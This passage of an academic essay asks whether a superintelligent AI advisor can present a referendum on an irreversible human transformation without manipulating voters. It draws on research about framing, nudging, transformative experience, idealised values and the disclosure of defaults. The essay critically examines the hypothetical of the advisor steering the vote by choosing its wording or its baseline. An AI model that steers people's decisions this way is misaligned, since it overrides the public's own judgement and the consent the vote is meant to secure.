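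This is a good answer for doctors. But the advisor can reasonably be expected to know about very many framing effects, so the main limit on its duty would be how much voters can absorb. It would have to decide which effects to remove and how. Suppose that, whatever the ballot's wording, 56 percent of voters would approve the full change after an exercise in thinking like scientists and 44 percent after one in thinking like insurance agents. The exercises would have removed the effect of the wording, but the advisor could still determine the result by choosing between them.

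Gelfand (2022), in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, suggests that doctors use a "meta-nudge" to weaken nudges that are inappropriate or undesirable. That could help, but someone must still decide which nudges are inappropriate. Debiasing can also leave an effect of its own that needs removing. This regress would matter less if each round left a smaller effect than the one it removed, because stopping after a few rounds would then be reasonable. Whether the effects shrink in this way is an empirical question.

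### Measuring a public's consent

Chwang's standard can be called *frame-invariant consent*, meaning consent that a person would also have given under every other reasonable frame. To apply it to the referendum, the organisers need to know how many voters meet it. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, provide a method that shows each person only one frame, since asking someone twice may let the first question influence the second answer.

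Suppose organisers randomly divide a large sample of voters choosing between the full change and present life into two groups. One group reads a favourable description of the full change, and 62 percent approve. The other reads an unfavourable but equally accurate description, and 48 percent approve. If nobody is more likely to approve after reading the unfavourable description, the 48 percent who approved despite it represent voters who would approve either way. The 38 percent who refused despite the favourable description represent those who would refuse either way. The remaining 14 percent of voters would approve only if they read the favourable description.

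| Voters | Share of the public | Favourable frame | Unfavourable frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve either way | 48% | Approve | Approve |
| Refuse either way | 38% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Follow the frame | 14% | Approve | Refuse |

If *F* is the share who approve under the favourable frame and *U* the share who approve under the unfavourable one, approval among voters who choose consistently is

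*U* / (*U* + 1 - *F*) = 0.48 / 0.86,

or about 56 percent. Most consistent voters therefore want the full change, but the referendum would pass by 62 to 38 under one frame and fail by 48 to 52 under the other.

The method makes four assumptions:

1. Voters' preferences do not depend on the frame. This would be false if they thought the two descriptions referred to different outcomes, as some might with "enhancement" and "replacement".
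2. The frame that people see is unrelated to how they would choose. Assigning the frames at random ensures this.
3. People who would choose the same option under both frames really prefer it. This would be false if they shared a bias that neither frame removed, such as an irrational attachment to present life.
4. The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

The fourth assumption fails in the earlier example, where descriptions A and B appealed to different voters. Each description won 45 percent approval, so the method would classify every voter as consistent, even though 30 percent would have voted differently under the other description.

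Goldin and Reck also show what can be inferred without this assumption. Suppose 10 percent of voters react against the frame, perhaps because favourable descriptions make them suspicious. For the totals to remain 62 and 48 percent, 38 percent must approve either way, 28 percent must refuse either way, and 24 percent must follow the frame. Approval among consistent voters is then 38/66, or about 58 percent. Whenever the formula puts approval among consistent voters above half, their true approval is at least that high.

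The share of the whole public that gives frame-invariant consent has fallen from 48 to 38 percent, and it could be as low as 10 percent with the same totals. As more voters react against the frame, approval among consistent voters rises, but fewer people consistently approve. Reporting only the approval rate among consistent voters could therefore make support look much firmer than it is.

### Whether to count only consistent voters

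Goldin and Reck discuss referendums in a footnote. If half the voters see each wording, the result moves towards 50 percent, which can matter when a proposal needs more than a simple majority. Suppose a proposal needs two-thirds approval, and 55 percent of voters approve under either wording, 25 percent refuse under either, and 20 percent vote whichever way the wording favours. Dividing the wordings evenly produces 65 percent approval, so the proposal fails. It would pass if only the consistent voters counted, those whose vote doesn't depend on the wording, because 55/80, or about 69 percent, of them approve. Goldin and Reck say that isolating the consistent voters may be the best option in such cases.

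This makes sense if people who follow the frame have no real preference. It is harder to accept as a way of obtaining consent, because those people would also have to live with the result. In the 62–48 example, ignoring the 14 percent would turn 48 percent public approval into a majority. The organisers could not tell most of these voters that they had been left out, because the method estimates how many people follow the frame without identifying them.

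The people left out may also differ from everyone else. Goldin and Reck applied their method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. They estimated that 63 percent of employees would make the same choice whatever the pension default, and that 78 percent of these consistent employees wanted to be in the plan. Employees paid over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those paid under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the better paid were also about 41 points more likely to want to join. Counting only consistent employees would therefore give the well paid more influence. In a referendum, counting only consistent voters might give more influence to people who are used to reading about probabilities.

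The organisers could instead try to estimate what the 14 percent really prefer. Goldin and Reck estimated that 71 percent of the employees who followed the default wanted to be in the plan, assuming they had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and income. A different model, in which people ignore a default when enough is at stake, gave an estimate of 56 percent.

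In the referendum, the full change would have majority support if more than one in seven of those who follow the frame really preferred it. An advisor could easily claim this, but the votes alone could not confirm it. Under all four assumptions, the votes show only that between 48 and 62 percent of the public prefer the full change. Without the fourth assumption, the range is 10 to 100 percent.

### Requiring approval under the least favourable frame

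A stricter rule would allow the full change only if a majority approved it under the least favourable reasonable frame. In the example, approval under that frame falls to 48 percent, so the change would not go ahead. This rule would address much of Hanna's complaint, because the presenter could no longer get approval by choosing a flattering frame from the list. If the gap between the frames stayed at 14 points, the rule would mean requiring more than 64 percent approval under the favourable frame. The organisers could therefore measure the framing effect in advance and raise the threshold by that amount.

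The rule favours refusal, however. Refusal wins 52 percent under the unfavourable frame but only 38 percent under the favourable one, so it would fail the same test. Neither option has a majority under both frames, and the rule then defaults to refusal. As with a high threshold, this is reasonable when a refusal is easier to reverse than an approval. But if waiting might itself cause permanent harm, inaction rather than approval may be the option that should have to win under its least favourable frame.

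A majority under every frame need not consist of the same people. Suppose 40 percent of voters approve a change under both descriptions A and B, 15 percent only under A, 15 percent only under B, and 30 percent under neither. The change passes with 55 percent under either description, though only 40 percent of voters give frame-invariant consent. This seems acceptable if everyone reads the same description, because the choice of description would not change the result. But if the advisor can choose a description for each voter, approval could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent, so a majority under each description is not enough.

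To guard against this, the rule could require the same majority of the public to consent under every frame. But this becomes very hard to satisfy as the number of frames grows. If ten descriptions each won 95 percent approval and each put off a different 5 percent of the public, only half would approve under all ten.

Somebody must also decide which frames are reasonable. Opponents might propose "the end of the human species", which supporters would call unfair. Checking the frame for accuracy cannot settle the dispute if people disagree about whether anyone survives the change. The test would be too easy if it used only mild variations, but approval might be impossible if it included every frightening description that someone considers accurate. Chwang's advice to deal with the most important effects seems sensible here too, but the advisor would be the best at finding those effects and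 could influence the result by leaving some out.

Finally, the same public cannot vote afresh under each frame. After one vote, people know the result, have argued about it and may want to be consistent. Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people see frames can affect their choices. The organisers would need a separate random sample for each frame, as in the example. With 10,000 people in each sample, chance would typically move each result by about half a percentage point, so the organisers could distinguish 48 percent from 50 with some confidence.

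Most voters would then never be asked under the least favourable frame, so the test would rely on what they would have said. This is less troubling than the hypothetical consent that Chwang rejects, because the public would still have to approve the change in a real vote, and hypothetical answers could only block it.

The samples should also resemble the voters on the day of the vote. People who have debated the change for months might respond less to a new description than people who have just heard of it, or they might be attached to a description they already know. The organisers should therefore run the test shortly before the vote, although many participants will already have seen the competing frames by then.

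## By whose judgement the advisor could choose a presentation

Suppose voters understand two descriptions of the full change equally well, but 62 percent approve after reading one and 48 percent after reading the other. Requiring the advisor to be accurate and clear doesn't determine which one it should use. The advisor could toss a coin. It could instead use whichever description leads people to the outcome that is better for them, but then it needs a standard for what is better. Libertarian paternalists say the standard should be people's own judgement.

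### The as-judged-by-themselves test

Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". As Pettigrew interprets this *as-judged-by-themselves test*, a nudge is legitimate if the person would agree to it afterwards, given unlimited time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no errors of reasoning. The nudger works out what she would say without asking her. Some people would rather make their own mistakes than let anyone steer them. The test can accommodate this preference by requiring that they would be glad of the nudge as well as its result.

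*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes people who already know what they want, people who struggle with self-control, and people who would be content with more than one result. Luke, an example of the first group, has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so he welcomes his doctor's text messages. Ted, an example of the second, wants to stop smoking and manages it when the government requires disturbing pictures on cigarette packets. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online, 70 percent said they had a self-control problem, although the economist Robert Sugden had doubted that people often admit to one.

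Mary and Thomas are harder cases. Mary is content with a cheap health plan because it was her default, but she would have been just as content with an expensive one if that had been the default. Thomas cannot decide whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing what he could lose without it, and he agrees. If the doctor had advised against it and stressed what he could lose by having it, he would have agreed not to have it.

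Sunstein points out that the test still rules out nudges that people end up disliking. If several results pass the test, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people usually pick when they choose actively. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) similarly advises regulators to defer to people's choices about their own lives only if those people are sufficiently informed and unbiased.

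Some voters in the referendum would be like Luke. For example, a woman who wants above all to keep her memories may have misread the passage about what happens to them, and the advisor can help her by explaining it again. But many voters would be more like Thomas, and Sunstein's fallbacks are less useful for them. Millions of people have chosen health plans after comparing them carefully, but the advisor would have no experienced choosers to consult because nobody has lived through the full change.

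### Approval that the change itself produces

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. A shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes has nothing to deliberate about and should just pick one (Oxford University Press, 2021). Big decisions are difficult because they change the person who makes them. Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends had. He had a child, became boring and was happy. She asks how anyone could assess whether he chose rightly: "Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

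L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and changes their values. Paul (2014) imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done so, and they tell you it is wonderful. They may be sincere, but becoming vampires may have given them a vampire's tastes. As Villiger (2024) explains, Paul thinks people cannot choose rationally in such cases because they cannot anticipate what the experience will be worth to them, and so cannot compare it with the alternative.

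The as-judged-by-themselves test has the same problem. If the full change makes people approve of it, their approval shows that the change worked on them but may not show that it was good for them. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with either choice. They think a direct measure of welfare might settle the matter, although it is doubtful whether such different lives can be compared on one scale.

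Later approval is sometimes good evidence. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who used to enjoy talking on the phone while driving. Vivid warnings changed his mind, and now he cannot imagine why anyone would do it. He can point to a danger that was there all along and that his earlier self would have recognised as a reason to stop. A transformed person might be able to point only to values she acquired from the transformation. The full transformation would probably both teach people new things and alter their values, so it would be hard to tell how much of their approval came from each.

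Pettigrew gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which later approval is clearly a bad guide. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She knows that if she does not wait, she will love her child and not wish for a different one. So she would be glad she had not waited, but this is a poor reason not to wait.

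An advisor could make the same mistake with accurate forecasts. Suppose 95 percent of people would be glad of the full change if they made it, and 95 percent would be glad they had refused if they refused. Telling voters only the first figure would make the change sound safe. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, warns that AI can make a radically uncertain future look like an ordinary risk by attaching a probability to it. Even if both forecasts are correct, voters cannot learn from them which set of values to use.

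### Weighing present and later values

An obvious repair, requiring approval both before and after, would stop a government from nudging a contentedly child-free person to adopt merely because she would love the child later. But Pettigrew argues that it would still allow some bad nudges. He gives two examples, scoring each life by how much the person values it.

| Case | When she judges | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
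|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before deciding, or after staying child-free | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | Before deciding, or after staying child-free | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

The Unhappy Parent prefers parenthood before and after adopting, so she would pass the repaired test. Yet adopting would make her value her life far less than she would have valued a child-free one. Pettigrew thinks she would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret.

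His own proposal treats a person as a group of present, past and future selves. When she decides, she acts for all of them, so she should use a weighted average of their values. She may give her present self more weight, particularly if she hardly recognises herself in the person she would become. If she weights her present self three to one, parenthood scores

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

for the Happy Parent, compared with 12 for staying child-free. For the Unhappy Parent it scores

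¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99,

compared with 120. Pettigrew allows a nudge if these weighted scores favour it both before and after. The Happy Parent's scores do, so the government may nudge her to adopt, but it may not nudge the Unhappy Parent.

These verdicts hold under most weightings. The Happy Parent verdict would reverse only if her present self had more than about 97 percent of the weight, and the Unhappy Parent verdict only if hers had more than about 93 percent. Other cases are more sensitive to the weights. Suppose a voter rates present life at 50 and the full change at 20, but would rate the full change at 90 after undergoing it. If she refuses, her values stay the same.

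| Weight on her present values | Full change | Present life | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 50 | Full change |
| 60% | 48 | 50 | Present life |
| 75% | 37.5 | 50 | Present life |

Pettigrew's method favours the voter's present life only if her present values have more than about 57 percent of the weight. That threshold rises with how strongly the change makes people approve of it. If the transformed voter would rate her new life at 1,000, the threshold would be about 97 percent. Pettigrew lets her ignore a future self whose values she finds morally abhorrent, but extreme contentment is not abhorrent. His method could therefore favour a transformation mainly because it made people extremely pleased with it.

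To apply the method, the advisor would need to know each voter's weights. Pettigrew suggests learning them from what people say and from their past choices. For example, a voter who says she cannot recognise herself in the person she would become probably gives that person little weight. An advisor that predicts people well might infer these weights well. But many people have never decided how much their future selves should count, even when saving for a pension.

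Pettigrew thinks it can be legitimate to nudge these people if they would set their weights in a particular way given the chance, and the nudge follows those weights. Otherwise the nudger is choosing their ends for them. He objects that this gives a government, or anyone else with great power over people's lives, an improper power to shape what they value, as party propaganda in schools would. He does not think that choosing people's ends necessarily violates their autonomy, since they may endorse those ends on reflection.

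The advisor has that kind of power, and knowing more would not remove the objection. The advisor can discover weights that voters already have or would settle on if asked. But if the voter in the table would put 50 percent on her present values after one fair explanation and 60 percent after another, she has no settled weight to discover, and the advisor would determine her answer by choosing the explanation.

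The advisor may also disagree with voters about what is rational. Pettigrew imagines someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and refuses to raise this to £200 because he cares little about his retired self. Pettigrew would allow nudging him to pay more if hearing the arguments about rationality would change his mind. If he knows the arguments and still disagrees, the nudger should respect his view. Likewise, the advisor should not treat voters as irrational just because they are more cautious about a permanent change than its theory of risk recommends.

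### When the later selves are other people

Most of the people who would live with the full change would be the voters' descendants, not the voters themselves later in life. A voter may be entitled to give little weight to her future self, but it is much less clear that a generation is entitled to do the same with everyone born after it.

Suppose the present generation rates the options as the voter in the table does, and that 100 later generations would each rate the full change at 90 if it went ahead, or present life at 50 if it did not. Giving the present generation three-quarters of the weight produces the same scores as before, 37.5 for the full change and 50 for present life. Each later generation then has only 0.25% of the weight, 1/300 of the present generation's share. If all 101 generations have equal weight, the full change scores about 89, even if the present generation rates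 it at zero, so the voters' own opinion would hardly matter. Equal weight would favour almost any transformation that later generations were satisfied with, although it sounds fair.

The full change might also affect how many people exist. Suppose it would lead to 200 future people who rate their lives at 30, while refusing would lead to 100 who rate theirs at 50. Refusing gives the higher average, but the change gives the higher total, 6,000 compared with 5,000. Pettigrew's weights always add up to one, so they produce an average. He notes that this is harmless in his examples but may be implausible when the number of selves differs, for the same reason that many philosophers reject average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare.

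Pettigrew holds that someone choosing for others must give everyone some weight but does not have to use the weights those people would use. This may be acceptable for a parent or an elected leader. It is harder to accept from the advisor, because voters disagree about how much their descendants' values should count, and that is one of the main questions in the referendum. If the advisor picks a weight and words the ballot to match, it has answered that question for them.

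### No inner chooser to consult

The as-judged-by-themselves test assumes that people have real preferences underneath their biases. Its critics call this a belief in an *inner rational agent*, a perfectly consistent chooser inside a fallible human being. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that behavioural economics gives good reason to doubt that such an agent exists. People often construct their preferences while choosing. A long-standing vegetarian is unlikely to order a steak, but the menu's font might affect which unfamiliar vegetarian dish she picks. She may have no preference among those dishes until she reads the menu.

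If so, people may be just as satisfied whichever way a nudge steers them, so their satisfaction cannot show which way was better. Hausman would rely on general rules about what is good for people, such as that fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse. A cafeteria manager can use that rule without knowing what any particular customer really wants. Customers for whom the rule is wrong can still choose the mousse.

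This is a sensible standard for desserts, because the rules are uncontroversial, the nudges are weak and anyone can ignore them. There are no comparably reliable rules about which kind of mind is best to have. Even the rule that it is better to be healthy gives little guidance on whether people should exchange their present aims for longer lives. And a minority that disagrees with the referendum's result cannot opt out of it. Some general rules may still help with the presentation, because they favour careful voting without favouring a particular result. One example is that people should not make a permanent decision while exhausted or in a panic.

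Social environments shape people's ends, the things they want for their own sake, as well as the means they choose. Burger lovers will still want burgers after a cafeteria hides them for a day, but if the law keeps burgers hidden for a generation, many people may grow up preferring salad. John Rawls similarly argued that economic systems create wants as well as satisfy them.

This creates a dilemma for defenders of the inevitability argument. If the fact that influence is unavoidable justifies steering people's means for their own good, it seems to justify steering their ends too. But libertarian paternalists define people's good by the ends people already have, so they would need another standard to judge which new ends were better. If they deny that inevitability justifies steering ends, they have to explain why it justifies steering means.

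An advisor that worded the ballot to match people's present values would still be helping to decide which values people have later. Similarly, in a society whose customs give most people a taste for unhealthy food, a government could nudge the occasional dieter back to what he usually prefers. This would satisfy his existing preference, but it would also help pass the custom on to his children.

One alternative is to promote what Rawls called *primary goods*, such as health and wealth, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. But Rawls's list depends on assumptions about human psychology that the full change might make false. People who never fell ill would have little use for better health care, and people with very different aims might not care about wealth. Where the remaining goods conflict, citizens would have to set priorities through democratic debate, and the advisor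 would have to choose how to present that debate too.

### What people would want if they knew more

The advisor could instead ask what people would want under better conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed this as a goal for a superintelligent AI. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is roughly what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better, lived up to their own ideals and had matured together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for box B, so giving him box A would not help him.

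An advisor could apply this standard by choosing the description that leads people to vote as they would if they were wiser. This is less drastic than replacing the vote with hypothetical consent, because people would still cast real votes. But the advisor would be choosing its words to make the vote match its own forecast. Forecasting what Fred would choose only requires adding one fact he lacks, while forecasting a vote on the full change may require predicting how people would resolve moral questions they have never considered.

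Yudkowsky recognises that such predictions can be unreliable. He uses *spread* for unpredictability in what someone would want, *muddle* for inconsistency, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. In his view, all three should weaken a recommendation to act more quickly than they weaken a warning against acting. If there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, he thinks this may be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to make them fill their lives with cheesecake.

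He also says that the AI should keep options open where humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made. By this standard, the advisor would need much stronger evidence to steer people towards a permanent change than to steer them away from one, unless refusing the change would also close off options.

The advisor should not always defer to present values, however. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Many would have been horrified that the federal government had made every state treat black people as equals, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If they could have vetoed that future, they would have prevented moral progress. This is a strong reason to give later values some weight, but the advisor would still not know whether a particular transformation would be progress or corruption, since the transformed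 people would presumably call it progress either way.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that different ways of idealising the same person may give different answers about what that person values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would regard it as an insight. If her idealised self must have full information, it has to read the novel, but she may reasonably doubt that the resulting egoist speaks for her.

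Asking the idealised self whether it approves of the procedure does not help. A procedure that brainwashed someone into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for the brainwashing. Carlsmith calls this kind of approval "too cheap". Transformation exposed the same weakness in the as-judged-by-themselves test, since the process being judged makes the person judging it favour it.

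People could instead choose a procedure by their present standards, but those standards may conflict. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to settle the matter by using the best one. Yudkowsky also accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and he would tolerate this as long as all the results are good. That may be reasonable for a choice between several good futures, but it doesn't tell the advisor what to do if one procedure recommends the full change and another recommends refusing it.

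### Framing inside the procedure

An idealised voter must also learn the facts in some order. Suppose the advisor simulates every voter thinking about the full change for a thousand years, once starting with the diseases it would end and once starting with the relationships it would alter. Both versions of each voter end up knowing the same facts. If 58 percent approve in the first simulation and 45 percent in the second, the result still depends on the advisor's framing, which voters cannot inspect inside the simulation.

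Better reasoning would probably remove some of this difference. A voter with perfect memory would not favour an argument merely because she heard it most recently. But Carlsmith worries that an early book, friendship or experience may change what she cares about, and so how she responds to everything that follows. This can happen without any lapse of memory or logic. The advisor could average over many orders, but it would still have to decide which experiences to include and how much weight to give each version of the voter.

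Carlsmith allows that reasonable idealisation procedures might converge, or at least agree about some things. Hardly any idealised version of a person would want to spend her life eating bricks, for example. The advisor could use such agreement to rule out some futures. If every plausible procedure leads to rejecting a future in which everyone is in constant pain, the advisor has good reason not to steer voters towards it, even if many would vote for it under some description. Where plausible procedures disagree about the transformation as a whole, none of them has the authority to determine the ballot's wording.

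Carlsmith suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person may listen to or reject. On this view, the superintelligent advisor could tell a voter what several wiser versions of her might conclude and why they differ, but it should not choose words that make her vote as one of them would. She would still have to decide which of them, if any, she wanted to resemble.

### When nobody can correct the verdict

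If many employees leave a pension they joined by default, the employer learns that the default was probably a mistake. After an irreversible transformation, nobody can leave, and everyone able to report on it has been changed by it. Suppose transformed people are 99 percent likely to approve of the change, whether it was good or bad by present standards. Their approval would then provide no evidence about whether it was good.

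The partial change could give better evidence, because people could try it and then stop. But if it altered their values, they might never want to stop, and it would be reversible only in theory. The organisers would learn more if volunteers agreed beforehand to stop for several months before judging it, because the volunteers would then remember both ways of living. Even so, the partial change might have lasting effects on them, and its results might not apply to the full change.

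The voter who rates present life at 50 shows why the order of events matters. If she gives three-quarters of the weight to whatever values she holds at the time, the full change scores 37.5 before the vote, so she should refuse. After the change, her new values have three-quarters of the weight, and the score is

¾ × 90 + ¼ × 20 = 72.5.

She would now approve of the nudge by a wide margin, without finding any mistake in her earlier reasoning. Pettigrew's test requires her approval both before and after the change, so it forbids the nudge. But if the advisor used only the later score and steered everyone into the change, nobody who still held the earlier values would be left to object.

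## Whether disclosing the presentation restores consent

An advisor that has no neutral wording, and no accepted standard for choosing among non-neutral ones, can still be open about its choice. It can tell voters that it chose one description of the full change over another, why it did so, and how much the choice affects the vote. Much of the unease about nudges comes from their secrecy, so *disclosure* seems like a natural remedy. It also seems easy, since the advisor only has to add a page to the voting guide.

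### What there is to disclose

The advisor could tell voters five things: that presentation affects votes in general, that their guide uses a particular presentation choice, what effect it expects from that choice, what the choice is for, and which alternatives it rejected. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish three similar facts about a cafeteria. The healthy food is at eye level, its position might influence what people pick, and somebody put it there for that reason. A customer can easily know the first fact without suspecting the other two.

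*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) distinguishes type from token transparency, which is related to the difference between general disclosure and disclosure about a particular case. A government has *type transparency* if it publicly records that it uses nudges, even if nobody can spot a particular one. *Token transparency* requires that people can recognise each nudge when they meet it. Bovens asks for token transparency, at least for people who are watchful. In the referendum, a line in the rules saying that the advisor knows how its words affect votes would provide only type transparency. Token transparency would require that a voter reading about "thirty more healthy years" could tell that this phrase raises approval and that the advisor knew it.

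Thaler and Sunstein borrow a principle from Rawls, that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Hausman and Welch consider this too weak and want governments to actually inform people, even if the nudge then stops working. Their objection is stronger against a superintelligent advisor, because it could mount an impressive public defence of almost any wording, so requiring only that it be able to do so would rule out very little.

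Bovens suspected that disclosure would weaken many nudges, because the psychological mechanisms behind them typically work better "in the dark". His example is people who add an expensive radio to a new car but would never spend that much on the same radio a day later. When somebody points this out, they usually try to be more consistent. Some decide against the radio, and others decide they might as well buy it the next day. If voters reacted to disclosure in the same way, it would be an effective remedy, because they would vote on their own judgement rather than be swayed by the wording.

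### Experiments with disclosed defaults

Researchers have tested this mostly with defaults. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life care. For each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, an answer was already ticked. These defaults favoured prolonging life on some forms and comfort on others. Among people who were not told about the defaults, 47 percent of answers favoured comfort when that was the default and 30 percent when prolonging life was. Among people who read about the defaults beforehand, the figures were 51 and 41 percent. The warning may therefore have narrowed the gap from 17 points to 10, but it did not close it.

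That warning explained what a default was and mentioned that another group had the opposite one, but it didn't say that defaults sway people. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar tested a fuller disclosure at a stand offering free hot chocolate. A sign explained that whipped cream was the default because the stand wanted to encourage a more indulgent choice, and that people tend to stick to defaults. With the sign, 90 percent took cream when it was the default and 2 percent when it was not. Without the sign, the figures were 100 and 6 percent.

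People might not bother to resist a default about whipped cream, so Steffel and colleagues also tested one with a more self-interested motive. Participants imagined renting a flat from a landlord who offered 14 energy-saving extras for a higher rent. Some learned that he wanted to help the environment, and others that he wanted a tax break. Either before or after they chose, he explained how the default would affect their choices. Participants accepted about 11 extras when these were included by default and between 5 and 6 when they had to ask for them. Explaining the default beforehand did not shrink this difference, whatever the landlord's motive. Across four experiments, the default effect was d = 1.29 with disclosure and 1.16 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

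Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021) got a different result in *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?* They gave 1,098 people online a 50-cent bonus, which they could keep or share with UNICEF. With no nudge, 46 percent gave something. When the form had "yes" already selected, 62 percent did. When a message also pointed this out and said that defaults have a large impact on choices, 50 percent did. Disclosure removed about three-quarters of the default's effect. The drop is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.025), but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided one. Disclosure made no significant difference to two other nudges, one telling people that most others donate and one asking them what was morally right.

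The three sets of notices disclosed different things, which makes their results harder to compare.

| What people learned | Loewenstein and colleagues | Steffel and colleagues | Gråd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults affect people's choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| This choice has a default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Why it has this default | Only that it was part of a study | Yes | Only in general terms |
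| What the other default would have been | Yes | Usually | No |
| How large an effect to expect | No | No | Only that it can be large |

None of them gave people a figure for the effect on the choice in front of them, as the advisor could.

### What the reviews find

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 on a scale similar to Cohen's *d* (uncertainty range 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no detectable effect on people's attitudes or intentions. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021), a review of 61 studies, found transparent defaults about as effective as covert ones.

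The small advantage of disclosed nudges is doubtful. Two corrections for publication bias turned it slightly negative, at -0.09 and -0.04, while a third raised it to 0.40. In studies that registered their plans in advance, the average was only 0.04. Most of the studies also lacked a group that received no nudge, so we can't tell whether the nudge itself had any effect. In those that did have such a group, disclosed nudges did no better or worse than covert ones. The evidence suggests that disclosure does not usually weaken a nudge much, but not that it strengthens one.

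Even this conclusion applies mainly to defaults, which account for 88 percent of the effects, while the advisor would be disclosing a different kind of influence, its wording and its choice of baseline. The nudges closest to wording are those that change the information people receive. They account for nine of the effects on behaviour, and their average was -0.06, too close to zero to show any difference. Only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or a website.

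Michaelsen (2024) suggests in *Transparency and nudging* that many participants may not have understood the disclosures. In several studies, only about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had just read. In two experiments, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option even without a disclosure, and almost 60 percent noticed it when a disclosure mentioned it.

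With figures like these, an experiment could miss a real effect of disclosure. Suppose a default moves people by 20 points if they do not notice it and has no effect if they do. Without a notice, two-thirds of people fail to notice the default, and the average effect is about 13 points. With a notice, 40 percent still fail to notice it, and the average is 8 points. Disclosure would have eliminated the effect for everyone it reached, but the averages would differ by only about 5 points, which a study of a few hundred people could easily miss. But Michaelsen mentions some signs that people who understand a notice behave much like everyone else, so poor understanding is probably not the whole explanation.

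A notice that discloses a default can also be a nudge itself. One notice told participants that keeping the default would guarantee that the researchers could reach their objectives. Many of these participants came from online panels, where researchers approve their work before they get paid, so they had a reason to comply. In another experiment that Michaelsen describes, the notice affected behaviour even without the default, and by nominally more than the default did. If a notice exposes a default but also encourages people to follow it, the two effects may cancel, and an experiment would then find that disclosure makes no difference.

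Finally, the stakes in the experiments were usually a few cents or a few minutes of extra work. Voters deciding the future of human nature would probably read a disclosure more carefully, and they might resent steering that they would overlook on a survey form. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much disclosure would change a referendum, although nobody has tested this.

### Two ways to read the same result

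If disclosure leaves a nudge about as strong as before, governments can be honest about their nudges and lose little of their effect. Defenders of nudging have good reason to welcome this, because it answers the charge that nudges depend on deception. But it also means that people who are told about a nudge are still influenced by it. Steffel and colleagues conclude from their experiments that businesses can disclose their defaults without making them less effective, and that disclosure alone therefore does not protect consumers.

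The purpose of disclosure determines which conclusion matters more. A charity seeking donations would be disappointed by the drop from 62 to 50 percent that Gråd and colleagues found. Referendum organisers want to know what the public thinks, so they would consider a notice successful if it brought people closer to what they would have done without a default.

In the earlier example, the full change won 62 percent approval under a favourable description and 48 percent under an unfavourable one. Suppose a notice about the description moves these figures to 60 and 50 percent. The advisor has been honest with everyone, but the full change still wins easily under the favourable description and ties under the unfavourable one.

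Theories of consent differ on whether disclosing the presentation is enough. On Dougherty's account, an advisor that explains its wording clearly has arguably done its duty to help people decide, so a voter's approval can be valid even if the wording helped produce it. Frame-invariant consent is more demanding. It requires that her answer be the same under other wordings, so disclosure secures it only if it changes how she responds to the wording. Dougherty's account is attractive for a single patient, who has had a fair chance to choose, but less so for a referendum whose outcome the wording can still decide.

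### Whether following a known frame endorses it

A defender of disclosure could reply that voters who know about a frame and still follow it have accepted its influence, and this is sometimes right. A diner has no grounds for complaint if she orders the first wine on the list knowing that the restaurant puts the wine it most wants to sell there. The results of Gråd and colleagues seem to support this reply. Participants who felt that a nudge was an attempt to manipulate them gave to charity about as often as people who had received no nudge, while the other nudged participants gave more often. Perhaps people who object to a nudge ignore it, and those who follow it do not mind it. But the researchers asked about manipulation after the decision, and someone who has just given to charity may not like to think that she was manipulated into it.

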